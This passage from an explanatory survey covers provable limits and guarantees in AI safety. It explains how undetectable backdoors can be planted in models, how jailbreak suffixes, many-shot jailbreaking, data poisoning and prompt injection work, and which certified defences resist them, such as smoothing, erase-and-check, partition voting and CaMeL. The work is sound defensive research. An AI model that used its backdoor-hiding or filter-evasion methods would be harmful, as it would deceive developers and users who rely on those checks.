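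Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B Chat. Nobody knows how to extract a bad component from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly on one trait, agreeableness, and fed text from the copy to the original. The original's behaviour moved towards the copy's after about three sentences, close to what their fitted values of α and β implied. A protective prompt delayed this shift by about one sentence. For the base model, the estimate of β was a fifth as large. They conjecture that preference training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish from good behaviour, which would partly cancel the benefit.

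A nonzero probability of bad behaviour is not enough to satisfy the theorem's mixture assumption. Any distribution can be split into two parts, but the theorem requires one part to stay bad after every prompt and to have a fixed positive weight α. Consider a model that behaves badly in 1% of its sentences regardless of what came before. It produces n bad sentences in a row with probability 0.01ⁿ. A component that behaved badly more than half the time would give long, mostly bad texts far more probability than the model does, and beyond some length no fixed α could make up the difference. The model therefore has no component that meets the requirement, and no prompt can raise its rate of bad behaviour above 1%.

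Many-shot jailbreaking shows that real models tend to continue the behaviour they find in their context. The attack's success follows a power law rather than the steady gain per sentence in the example, but Wolf and colleagues extend their result to cases where β shrinks as the prompt grows. However, Qi and colleagues trained a model to return to refusing after a harmful opening, which makes bad behaviour less persistent. It's unknown whether such training can remove the persistent component entirely. The theorem is therefore best read as explaining why suppressing a behaviour may be fragile, with some support from one family of models. It also covers only the next sentence, and harmful instructions are usually longer.

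### Backdoors that nobody can find

An attacker who trains the model can do more than one who only writes prompts. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly so that the classifier approves it. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

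If the bank has only black-box access, the company can do this with any classifier using digital signatures. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, but that anyone can check with a public key. The company adds a check that reads one part of the application as a message and another part as its signature, and changes the classifier's answer if the signature is valid. Ordinary applications practically never contain a valid signature, and the bank can't forge one, so it can't find any input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography relies on them.

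Someone who could read the weights might notice the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide. But that person still couldn't produce an input of their own that triggers it, even after seeing some of the company's altered applications.

Hiding a backdoor from someone with white-box access is harder, and the proof covers only much simpler models. Goldwasser and colleagues used networks with one hidden layer, whose weights are random and stay fixed, so that only the output weights wᵢ are trained. The network classifies an input x by the sign of

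Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)),

where gᵢ and bᵢ are the random numbers. A cosine changes sign when its argument shifts by half a turn. The attacker therefore draws each gᵢ from a special distribution for which gᵢ·k, with k the secret key, is always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to any input then reverses every cosine, and with them the classification.

These numbers look like ordinary random ones to anyone without the key. Telling them apart efficiently would mean solving lattice problems that cryptographers consider hard even for quantum computers. The bank could inspect all the weights and training data, and even confirm that the company ran the agreed program, without discovering that the random numbers were rigged. A similar construction works for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, a common type of unit that outputs zero for negative inputs, but it relies on a different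 assumption, that finding a planted pattern in random data is hard. With both of these backdoors, unlike the signature version, anyone who sees an application before and after alteration can subtract one from the other to get the key.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that any network can be rebuilt, with one extra layer, so that it computes exactly the same function but has a gradient of zero for every loss. Gradient descent never changes the rebuilt network, so further training on clean data can't remove a backdoor from it. A developer who fine-tuned it would notice that nothing had changed, though, so the result is more useful as a proof of what is possible than as a practical attack.

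The white-box result does not cover language models, which have many layers and train all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors would survive gradient descent, and whether a backdoor can be both undetectable to someone who reads the weights and impossible to copy from examples. The theorem also assumes an attacker who controls the training program or the finished weights. Someone who only poisons the data has much less control, and Goldwasser and colleagues think existing statistical methods would probably detect such an attack. The theorem is therefore mainly a warning about models from untrusted suppliers.

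The result also limits attempts to prove that a finished classifier resists small changes to its inputs. If an honest training method produces robust classifiers, the attacker can produce one that looks the same but has an adversarial example near every input. An efficient checker that never approves the bad classifier must almost always reject the good one too, because it can't tell them apart. The checker needs further evidence, such as proof that the random numbers used in training were generated honestly.

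### Catching a trigger when it arrives

A defender may only need to recognise a backdoor's trigger when someone uses it, without knowing beforehand whether the model contains a backdoor. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied this easier task as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The players use functions from an agreed class F, which map every input to 0 or 1.

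1. The attacker chooses a source of inputs D and an original function f from F.
2. A trigger x* is drawn at random from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but on at most a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input, or f* with x*, and has to say which. The defender can read the whole function and run it on other inputs from D.

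Defence is possible because the trigger is drawn at random in the second step. An attacker who could choose the trigger, or choose f after seeing it, could make the two cases look exactly alike.

For a defender with unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on the VC dimension of the class, a standard measure of how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number d of inputs that functions in the class can label in all 2ᵈ possible ways. For example, the rule "answer 1 above some threshold" has a VC dimension of 1. It can give a single number either label, but it can't label a small number 1 and a larger one 0. The best success probability the defender can be sure of is

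1 − Θ(d × ε), or ½ if that is larger,

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". So the defender wins reliably if the backdoor affects a much smaller share of inputs than 1/d.

The proof turns a learning algorithm into a detector. The defender runs the suspect function on a random sample of inputs, learns a new function from the outputs, and uses it to predict the output for the suspicious input. If the sample contains no input on which f and f* differ, the prediction is based only on the honest function's behaviour. A mismatch between the prediction and the suspect function's output then suggests a backdoor. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote.

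Suppose the backdoor affects one input in a million and the VC dimension, d, is 1,000. A sample of 200,000 inputs has at most a 20% chance of including an affected one, and a good learner gets a new answer wrong at most 0.5% of the time. With enough votes, the proof guarantees the defender a success rate of about 98.5%. If d were 200,000, it would guarantee nothing. For neural networks, the VC dimension generally grows with the number of weights, so the backdoor would have to be extremely rare for the guarantee to hold. A long random trigger string could easily be that rare, but the general learning algorithm in the proof takes exponential time.

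A defender with only a realistic amount of computing power can still use the same voting method if an efficient algorithm can learn any function in the class from examples. The reverse isn't true, since some classes are easy to defend but hard to learn.

Christiano and colleagues prove that the class of all circuits of moderate size has no efficient defence, assuming that one-way functions exist and that programs can be obfuscated so that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the obfuscated versions of two programs with the same behaviour. The attacker starts with a function whose yes-or-no answers look random to anyone without its key. To insert the backdoor, the attacker removes the part of the key needed to compute the answer at x* and stores the opposite answer for that input. The obfuscation hides this special case, and the defender can't tell that the stored answer is wrong because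 the right one would look just as random.

Decision trees, which answer by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, can be defended much faster than by learning. The defender counts how many questions the tree asks about the suspicious input before answering. Suppose that inputs are uniformly random, the trees have at most 1,000 end points, and the backdoor affects at most one input in a trillion. A random input reaches an end point 20 or more questions deep with a probability of at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%. The honest tree therefore almost certainly answers the trigger, x*, within 19 questions. If the backdoored tree also did so, the two trees would disagree on every input that shares x*'s answers to those questions. There are at most 38 of them, so this would be at least one input in 2³⁸, or about 275 billion, which is more than the backdoor can affect. The backdoored tree must therefore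 ask at least 20 questions about the trigger, which reveals the backdoor.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function computes its answer. Researchers hope to build this kind of defence for neural networks by reading activations, but nobody has proved a similar result for them. Even for logical formulas, the obvious version, which looks for unusual combinations of signals at single gates, fails. One formula in the paper has a backdoor on a single input, but on random inputs every gate receives every combination of signals at least an eighth of the time, so this detector would find nothing.

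The game matches real attacks only partly. The attackers who poisoned language models in the experiments chose their own triggers, so the positive results don't apply to their attacks. Christiano and colleagues consider it unlikely that ordinary training would produce the obfuscated circuit used in their negative result. They think a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense, since people find networks hard to reverse-engineer. But a developer who trained the model has its data and training history, which might make detection feasible. In their construction, a defender who had the original key could easily recognise the trigger.

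### Filters outside the model

A company can also put a separate filter around a model instead of changing the model itself. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient prompt filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones for some language models. It also identifies settings in which filtering the model's answers is computationally infeasible.

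The filters in this theorem have only black-box access to the model, so the result doesn't apply to classifiers that read its activations. The theorem proves that such models exist, but it doesn't show that any company's model is one of them. Wei and colleagues made a related but informal point about filters weaker than the model they guard. The theorem rules out a filter guaranteed to work with every model, but experiments are still needed to measure how well a particular filter works with a particular model.

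### Why undecidability does not settle the matter

Some recent papers make a more sweeping argument from the theory of computation. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can answer every instance of it correctly. The best-known example is the halting problem, deciding whether a given program will ever stop, which Alan Turing proved undecidable in 1936.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, applies this to a gatekeeper who checks programs written by an AI assistant. For any computation, one can write a program that first runs it and then, only if it finishes, performs a forbidden action. The program is safe exactly when the computation never finishes, so a method that could certify every safe program would also solve the halting problem. Such a program can be short and readable. One of Pérez-Acle's examples searches for an even number above 2 that is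 not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. It is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been unable to settle for centuries.

Violations are easier to prove than safety. If a program will eventually perform the forbidden action, running it for long enough will show this, but no finite run proves that it never will. Pérez-Acle also shows how to find, for any given set of correct rules, a safe program that the rules fail to approve. The program searches for its own approval under the rules and misbehaves if it finds one. Correct rules never approve an unsafe program, so the search goes on forever without finding an approval, and the program never misbehaves.

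Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, relies on Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. The preprint concludes that no algorithm can provide infallible, complete and feasible certification that highly general AI systems are safe. It reaches a similar conclusion about whether a system will remain safe after modifying itself.

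These theorems are about algorithms that must give the right answer for every program, so they don't show that any particular program is impossible to check. We can see that a program that adds two numbers and prints the result will stop, even though no algorithm solves the halting problem for every program. A developer can also refuse to run any program she can't prove safe. She will reject some safe programs, but the theorems don't prevent her from being right about the ones she accepts. Pérez-Acle makes much the same point, and proves under what conditions a gatekeeper can have a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse.

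A language model also differs from the unlimited programs in these proofs. It performs a fixed amount of computation for each token, and both its input and its answer have a maximum length. The number of possible inputs is therefore finite, and in principle one could try them all and compute the probability of every possible answer. In practice there are far too many to try. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ inputs of just 20 tokens, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. But the obstacle is now the amount of computation required, which a better method might reduce.

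Both authors accept this distinction. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the safety of one fixed finite system is decidable, though it may be infeasible to check. Melo and colleagues had argued in 2025 that restricting AI to finite systems that always halt solves the problem. Gumbau Mezquita responds in the preprint by citing Trakhtenbrot's theorem that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. This is again a result about infinitely many systems at once. It matters if a system can turn itself into any of them, but not if a developer wants to check one fixed set of weights.

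Pérez-Acle proves how long checking a program can take in the finite case. With a time limit of T steps, a checker can run the program for T steps and observe what it does. But any checker that is always right must spend nearly that long on some programs. Otherwise, a program could run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicted. A machine with m bits of memory has 2ᵐ possible states, so a complete check could take about that many steps.

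Undecidability is more relevant to agents that can write and run programs, since those programs can be as complicated as the ones in the proofs. Here too, a developer can set a time limit and run the programs in a sandbox that blocks the forbidden action. Pérez-Acle shows that, in the worst case, no advance check that is always right can be much faster than running the program in this way.

### Hard in the worst case

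Complexity theory studies how fast the computation needed to check a finite network grows with the size of the problem. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) lists several discouraging results. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Every known algorithm for such problems takes exponential time on some instances, and most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can avoid this. Language models use a type of network called a transformer, and Bergsträßer and colleagues found in 2026 that verification is even harder for an idealised transformer in which each part of the network attends to only one earlier position at a time.

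Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, gives a typical proof. It starts with a logical formula and constructs a model that behaves unsafely on exactly the inputs that make the formula false. The model is safe if and only if the formula is true for every input, so a fast method for verifying safety could also be used to recognise formulas that are always true. Recognising them is a coNP-complete problem, which means that a counterexample is easy to check but there is probably no fast general way to show that none exists.

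Yao also claims that verification is just as hard if we tolerate a small error rate. The proof requires the tolerance to be smaller than the lowest nonzero error rate the model could have, so only a model with no errors can meet it. For 100-bit inputs that are all equally likely, this means a tolerance below about 10⁻³⁰. Yao says that a practical standard of one failure in a billion falls within the hard range for sufficiently complex systems. But by Yao's own formula, the range shrinks as systems become more complex, so the practical standard ends up outside it. If inputs are drawn at random, the 3/n rule requires about three billion tests without a failure to verify that standard, which is a lot of testing but not impossible in the way the theorem suggests.

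Another of Yao's theorems is that the robustly safe settings of a ReLU network's weights have zero volume, so training would practically never find one. The proof sketch assumes that a tiny change to the weights can always make a safe network unsafe, but this is true only of networks on the border between safe and unsafe. For example, a network that refuses every input in some bounded range by a wide margin will still refuse them all after any sufficiently small change to its weights. Such a network is useless, but it and all the networks close to it are safe, so the theorem can't be true in general.

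The papers by Yao, Pérez-Acle and Gumbau Mezquita are preprints with no reported peer review. Their basic hardness and undecidability arguments are standard, and the papers' weaknesses are mostly in their broader conclusions.

Even a correct hardness theorem describes only the worst instances. The general problem of solving logical formulas is NP-complete, but programs routinely solve industrial formulas with huge numbers of variables by using the structure in them. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that the difficult cases were adversarial rather than typical. Großmann also notes that worst-case results don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

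Yao replies that the worst case is the right one to consider for advanced AI, since a capable system may search for the exact situations where its safeguards fail. This argument conflates the worst input with the worst model. An attacker, or the system itself, may well find the worst input for a given model, so a guarantee has to cover every input. But the hardness theorem is about the worst model that someone could give the verifier, and ordinary training isn't designed to encode a difficult logical formula in the weights.

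A malicious supplier might deliberately build a model that is hard to verify. The backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues are hard to detect for almost every choice of secret key, so anyone who accepts a model from a stranger has reason to take the worst case seriously. Nobody has proved that verification must be hard for a model that a developer trained on its own machines, but no known method works at the scale of a modern language model.

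## The guarantees that exist and how far they reach

A certificate is much weaker than a proof about every input, but it can still be useful. Most existing certificates cover a single input and prove that no change up to a stated size can alter the system's output for it. That output may still be wrong, as when a classifier gives a picture the same wrong label after every such change. When the change is to the training data, its size is the number of examples an attacker adds or removes.

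### Random noise and a vote

The best-known method for images is randomised smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the exact guarantee. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every pixel, classifies all the copies and outputs the most common label. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, and the classifier gives the winning label to a share p₁ of the noisy copies and the runner-up to a share p₂. Then no change to the image smaller than

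R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the outcome. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 90% and p₂ = 10%, the radius R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64.

The method works because the noise is much larger than the change. An attacker who alters the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies slightly, and the old and new clouds mostly overlap. Cohen and colleagues work out which possible classifier the shift would affect most. Even with that classifier, a change of size 0.5 in the example lowers the winning label's share only from 90% to 61%. The argument assumes nothing about the classifier, so it applies to networks of any size. Exact verification had at that time worked only on networks with about 100,000 activations.

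On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, one smoothed classifier labelled 67% of the test images correctly, and for 49% its answer was both correct and certified against changes up to size 0.5. A change of size 1.0 can alter 100 pixels by about a tenth of their range. For changes up to size 3.0, the best certified figure was 12%, from a classifier with more added noise, which reduced its ordinary accuracy to 44%. Because the system estimates p₁ and p₂ from samples, each certificate also has a small, known chance of being wrong.

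### What counts as a small change to a text

This kind of noise has no direct equivalent for text, so certificates for text usually count edits instead, such as tokens that an attacker adds or replaces. But an attacker has little reason to keep the number of edits small. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) points out that someone who wants a harmful answer from a chatbot doesn't have to hide the change from anybody. The added text may be longer than the request. The attacker can also reword the request, translate it or encode it in Base64, which may change every token but keep the meaning.

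A few added tokens can also completely change what a prompt means. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) give the example of a suffix that asks the model to refuse and explain why the request is dangerous. This suffix arguably makes a harmful request harmless, so a good detector should change its verdict. A certificate covering every suffix of that length would guarantee that the verdict stays the same even in this case, which is undesirable.

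### SmoothLLM and its assumption

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, adapted smoothing to jailbreaks. Their defence makes N copies of the prompt and randomly changes q per cent of the characters in each. The model answers every copy, and a judge decides which answers are harmful. If more than half are, the defence returns one of the harmful answers, and otherwise one of the others. Suffixes found by Greedy Coordinate Gradient are fragile, so most copies of such an attack fail. If each copy fails with probability α, the probability that the defence succeeds is

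Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)^(N−t), summed over all t from N/2 to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. For ten copies and α = 80%, this is 99.4%. The vote amplifies whichever outcome is more common, though. If α is only 40%, the defence succeeds 37% of the time.

The theorem's calculation of α assumes that the attack is k-unstable, meaning it fails if and only if at least k characters of the suffix have changed. An attacker's prompt need not satisfy this assumption. Readable prompts survive character changes much better than unreadable ones. SmoothLLM reduced the success rate of Greedy Coordinate Gradient to below 1% of test prompts on Vicuna and Llama 2, but it only halved the success rate of PAIR, which writes ordinary sentences, on Vicuna and GPT-4.

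*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that the strict assumption rarely holds in practice, because an attack's success rate falls gradually as more characters change. It substitutes a weaker assumption, that the attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε once k characters have changed. But ε has to be measured on known attacks, so the guarantee doesn't cover a new attack that survives these changes more often. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) repairs the scrambled copies before the model answers them, and its guarantee holds only if the disruption is strong enough.

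The defence runs the model N times for each prompt, usually up to 20, whereas smoothing for images needs hundreds or thousands of runs. Scrambling also makes the model perform worse on ordinary prompts. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues describe a variant that avoids most of this loss by answering the original prompt whenever the vote detects no attack.

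SmoothLLM's developers also tried an adaptive attack and found it no stronger than the ordinary one. Chen and colleagues later ran a stronger search with full access to the defended system. With SmoothLLM, three models still refused 62% to 68% of 50 harmful prompts, while refusals fell to zero under most defences without randomness. Chen and colleagues don't treat the remaining refusals as evidence of real robustness, because randomness makes a working prompt harder to find even where many exist.

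### Erasing tokens until the request reappears

Kumar and colleagues start from a filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. Such filters are easy to fool. Greedy Coordinate Gradient needed only 12 added tokens to reduce one filter's detection rate from 100% to zero. Their defence, erase-and-check, therefore runs the filter on shortened versions of the prompt as well:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
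2. Erase the last token and run the filter again, then erase the last two, and so on up to d tokens.
3. Reject the prompt if the filter labels any version as harmful.

If an attacker has added at most d tokens to the end of a harmful request P, one of the shortened versions is P itself. The defence therefore rejects the attack whenever the filter recognises P:

P(defence rejects P + suffix) ≥ P(filter rejects P), for every suffix of up to d tokens.

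This certificate holds regardless of how the attacker found the suffix. Calculating the certified detection rate only requires measuring how often the filter recognises plain harmful requests. The rate was 92% of 520 requests with Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% of 120 requests with DistilBERT, a much smaller model the researchers trained for the task.

The method can certify longer suffixes than smoothing because one alarm is enough to reject a prompt. With a majority vote over the same shortened versions, the longest certifiable suffix would be d/2 tokens. But rejecting a prompt after one alarm also makes mistakes on harmless prompts more likely, since every extra version is another chance for a false alarm. A harmless prompt may also contain a harmful one. If someone asks how to build a bomb disposal robot, erasing the last two words leaves a question about how to build a bomb. In the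 tests, the defence still passed 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT, but ChatGPT had written those prompts and they were short, with at most 33 tokens each.

Computing time becomes a problem when the attacker can put tokens anywhere in the prompt. If the defence covers up to d added tokens, the filter runs d + 1 times for a suffix and roughly n × d times for a single inserted block, where n is the length of the prompt. Checking for a single block of up to 30 tokens with DistilBERT took 0.3 seconds per prompt. If the added tokens can be scattered, the defence has to try every combination of tokens to remove. This took 0.32 seconds to cover two tokens, 4.59 seconds to cover four and 28.11 seconds to cover six. Removing up to 20 tokens from a 40-token prompt gives about 620 billion versions to check.

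The certificate also depends on the filter detecting the original request. If the attacker rewords the request, erasing parts of the prompt will not reveal a plain version. The guarantee therefore covers padding but not role play, encoding or euphemism. Many-shot jailbreaking pads the prompt with hundreds of invented exchanges, which is far more padding than these tests covered.

### The largest certified radii so far

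Chen and colleagues computed certificates against replaced tokens that hold for any detector. The smoothed detector judges random variations z of a prompt x and labels a share p₁ of them harmful. If f(z) is 1 when the detector flags z and 0 otherwise, the certificate comes from the worst conceivable detector with the same share:

minimise Σ f(z) P(z | altered prompt), given that Σ f(z) P(z | x) = p₁.

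They solve this as a knapsack problem, which means choosing the most valuable items that fit under a weight limit. A detector built on GPT-4o had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens on prompts from AdvBench, where harmful requests average about 16 tokens. In a narrower setting, where the attacker can replace tokens only in a padded region at the end, a detector built on Llama-3-8B had an average radius of 6.41 tokens, compared with the 20 tokens used in a standard suffix attack.

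Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, hide random tokens instead of replacing them, and fine-tune the model to judge a request from the tokens that remain. On Llama-3, they report that the share of gradient-based attacks that succeeded fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. But the condition they give for a certificate appears to be wrong. If the prompt has N tokens and each copy keeps k of them, a copy contains none of R altered tokens with probability

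P₀ = C(N − R, k) / C(N, k).

According to the paper, altering R tokens can't change the outcome if p₁ − p₂ > 1 − 2P₀. Suppose each copy keeps 30 of the prompt's 40 tokens, and the model refuses unless it sees one particular word. Without that word, the model refuses every copy, so p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0. An attacker who replaces one token with the word makes it visible in 75% of the copies and wins the vote. The word is hidden in the other 25%, so P₀ = 0.25 and the threshold is 0.5. Since p₁ − p₂ = 1, the condition wrongly certifies the prompt against this change.

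The altered tokens can lower the winner's share by up to 1 − P₀ and raise the runner-up's by as much, so a safe condition is p₁ − p₂ > 2(1 − P₀). If each copy keeps 10 of 40 tokens and the model refuses 99% of the copies, this condition certifies the refusal against two altered tokens, about the same as the GPT-4o detector. The error doesn't affect the measured success rates, which come from running attacks.

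### Votes among separately trained models

Voting also gives certificates against data poisoning. In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), the developer divides the training data into k parts and trains a separate classifier on each. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on that example, so a poisoned example can't affect where the others go. The classifiers then vote on each new input.

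Adding or removing one example changes only one classifier. At worst, that classifier's vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the gap by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the number of changes that can't alter the outcome is therefore

(n₁ − n₂)/2, rounded down,

or slightly less if the rule for breaking ties favours the runner-up. Suppose that 1,000 models split 700 to 300. After 199 poisoned examples, the winner still leads by at least 501 to 499, and with 200 the worst outcome is a tie. Replacing an example counts as two changes, because it removes one example and adds another. The guarantee makes no assumption about what the poison looks like or how the attacker made it.

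The table shows some of the results. The last column gives how many images can be added or removed while the system remains certifiably correct on half of the test images.

| Dataset | Training images | Parts | Accuracy without poison | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
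| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

More parts mean more votes, but each classifier learns from less data. Digits are easy enough to learn from 20 examples per classifier, but photographs are harder, and with 250 parts the classifiers disagree so much that the certificate gets smaller.

The guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger wouldn't have fooled the classifiers without the poison (*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, 2023). *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets somewhat larger certificates by using each example to train several classifiers. Much larger ones may be impossible. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least n clean examples to learn, no method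 can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned examples in a dataset of N. If so, partition aggregation is already within a constant factor of the best possible.

This is a problem for pretraining, because a model needs an enormous amount of text to learn a language. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents. To certify a prediction against that many, a developer would need at least 500 models, even if all of them agreed. Splitting the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model, which had 13 billion weights, would give each of the 500 models 520 million tokens, enough for about 26 million weights. The developer would have to replace one capable model with 500 very weak ones and run all of them for every token.

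Voting only over a later stage of training is more practical. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) splits an Anthropic preference dataset into 20 parts and trains a copy of the same base model on each, using models with 1 to 4 billion weights. With one poisoned comparison, the baseline method certified the first 20 to 26 tokens of an answer, but only 8 in harder cases. Twenty votes can never certify an answer against more than ten poisoned examples, while Rando and Tramèr needed about 2,100 for their attack. The certificate also doesn't cover poison in the pretraining data, which all 20 models share.

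### Correcting answers without finding the backdoor

An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, show that this is possible when the right answers have a known mathematical structure. The idea is easiest to see with a linear function f(x) = w·x, calculated in clock arithmetic so that sums wrap around. Someone has a suspicious input x and a possibly backdoored model g that usually computes f correctly. They draw a random input r and calculate

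g(x + r) − g(r).

If g is right both times, this equals f(x). x + r and r are each random on their own, so neither is likely to contain the trigger, even if x does. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, this calculation is wrong at most 2% of the time, and a majority vote over several values of r makes an error very unlikely.

The method needs only black-box access and works even against a backdoor that nobody could detect by reading the weights. But the user has to know what kind of function the right answers follow. Goldwasser and colleagues prove results for functions that are close to linear or polynomial, and for functions with a few large Fourier components (simple repeating patterns). Nobody knows a comparable rule for language, and the right summary of an email can't be worked out from summaries of random texts.

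### Proofs from an understanding of the network

Smoothing and voting both treat the network as a black box. Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to prove a network's accuracy by first working out how it computes its answers. They studied small transformers that output the largest number in a short list. Running such a network on every possible list would also prove its accuracy. With 64 possible numbers and lists of four, that takes 64⁴ runs, or about 17 million, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the length of the list.

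An explanation of how the network works can shorten the proof. Roughly, these networks attend most to the largest number and copy it to the output. A program can check the weights for this pattern and assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out, which gives a proven lower limit on accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how to grade explanations with this method, since a more faithful explanation should give a tighter limit from a shorter proof.

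The networks had a single attention layer and lacked the other components that make up much of a real language model. Gross and colleagues say the main obstacle is small errors with no structure to exploit. These errors may mostly cancel, but a proof has to allow for them all adding up, and over many steps this allowance can make the proven limit useless. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might settle for estimates of typical behaviour instead of worst-case proofs. That would make larger models easier to handle, but would give up the guarantee against an attacker who looks for the worst case.

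### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) argues that AI systems in safety-critical roles should meet standards at least as strict as those for critical infrastructure. Developers would have to show that a system above some level of risk or capability is safe before using it. The proposal has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

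The main objection is that the proof is only as good as the world model and the specification. Engineers have equations for a power grid, but no equations predict what a reader will do with a chatbot's answer. It is also unclear how to write "harmful answer" as a formula. A trained classifier could stand in for the definition, but then an attacker who fooled the classifier could get a harmful answer that still met the specification.

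There are two partial replies. First, a world model doesn't have to be exact if it errs on the side of allowing too many outcomes. Second, instead of covering the whole neural network, the proof could cover a simpler program that checks each proposed action and blocks any it can't prove safe. Both approaches work best in narrow settings with well-understood physics, and they restrict what the system can do. Dalrymple and colleagues believe such systems could remain competitive with ones that have no guarantees, but this hasn't been shown for general-purpose assistants.

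### Guarantees about the system around the model

A specification is much easier to write when it concerns where data may go rather than what a text means. CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a specification of where data may go. If a user asks an agent to forward the builder's latest invoice to her accountant, for example, the specification governs where the agent may send the invoice.

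1. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program: find the builder's latest email, pick out the invoice, look up the accountant's address, send the invoice there.
2. A second language model reads the email and returns the requested item. It has no access to tools.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It labels every value with its source and with who may see it.
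4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against a policy. For example, the policy may forbid sending an invoice to an address that came from an email.

An instruction hidden in the email can make the second model return the wrong attachment. But the instruction can't add a step to the program, because the first model wrote the program without seeing the email. It also can't redirect the invoice if the policy forbids that. CaMeL is one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues left out of their re-test.

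Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. The loss is larger with weak models, which are bad at writing the programs. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested 15 open models, most of them with fewer than 12 billion weights, and found that the programs failed to run in up to 68% of episodes. A program that doesn't run leaves the task undone but doesn't break the guarantee. By contrast, three other defences have the agent's model write the security rules, and those rules let attacks through on 11 to 14 of the 15 models.

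CapLite guarantees that injected text can't add an action that changes anything, and that any action that does change something uses only recipients, amounts, objects and destinations the user stated. It doesn't rely on the model to write any rules. No attack succeeded in 13,935 attempts on AgentDojo, and CapLite used about 17,000 tokens per episode, compared with about 95,000 for CaMeL. The guarantee also rules out some legitimate requests, such as "pay this bill" when the user doesn't state the amount.

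These guarantees depend on the interpreter being correct. CaMeL's interpreter runs a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that features such as Python's error handling make it hard to prove strong claims about where information flows. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, designed a small programming language for agents instead, and used the proof checker Lean to verify a theorem about it. The theorem says, roughly, that if two runs differ only in the untrusted text u, then

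P(trusted results | u) = P(trusted results | u′),

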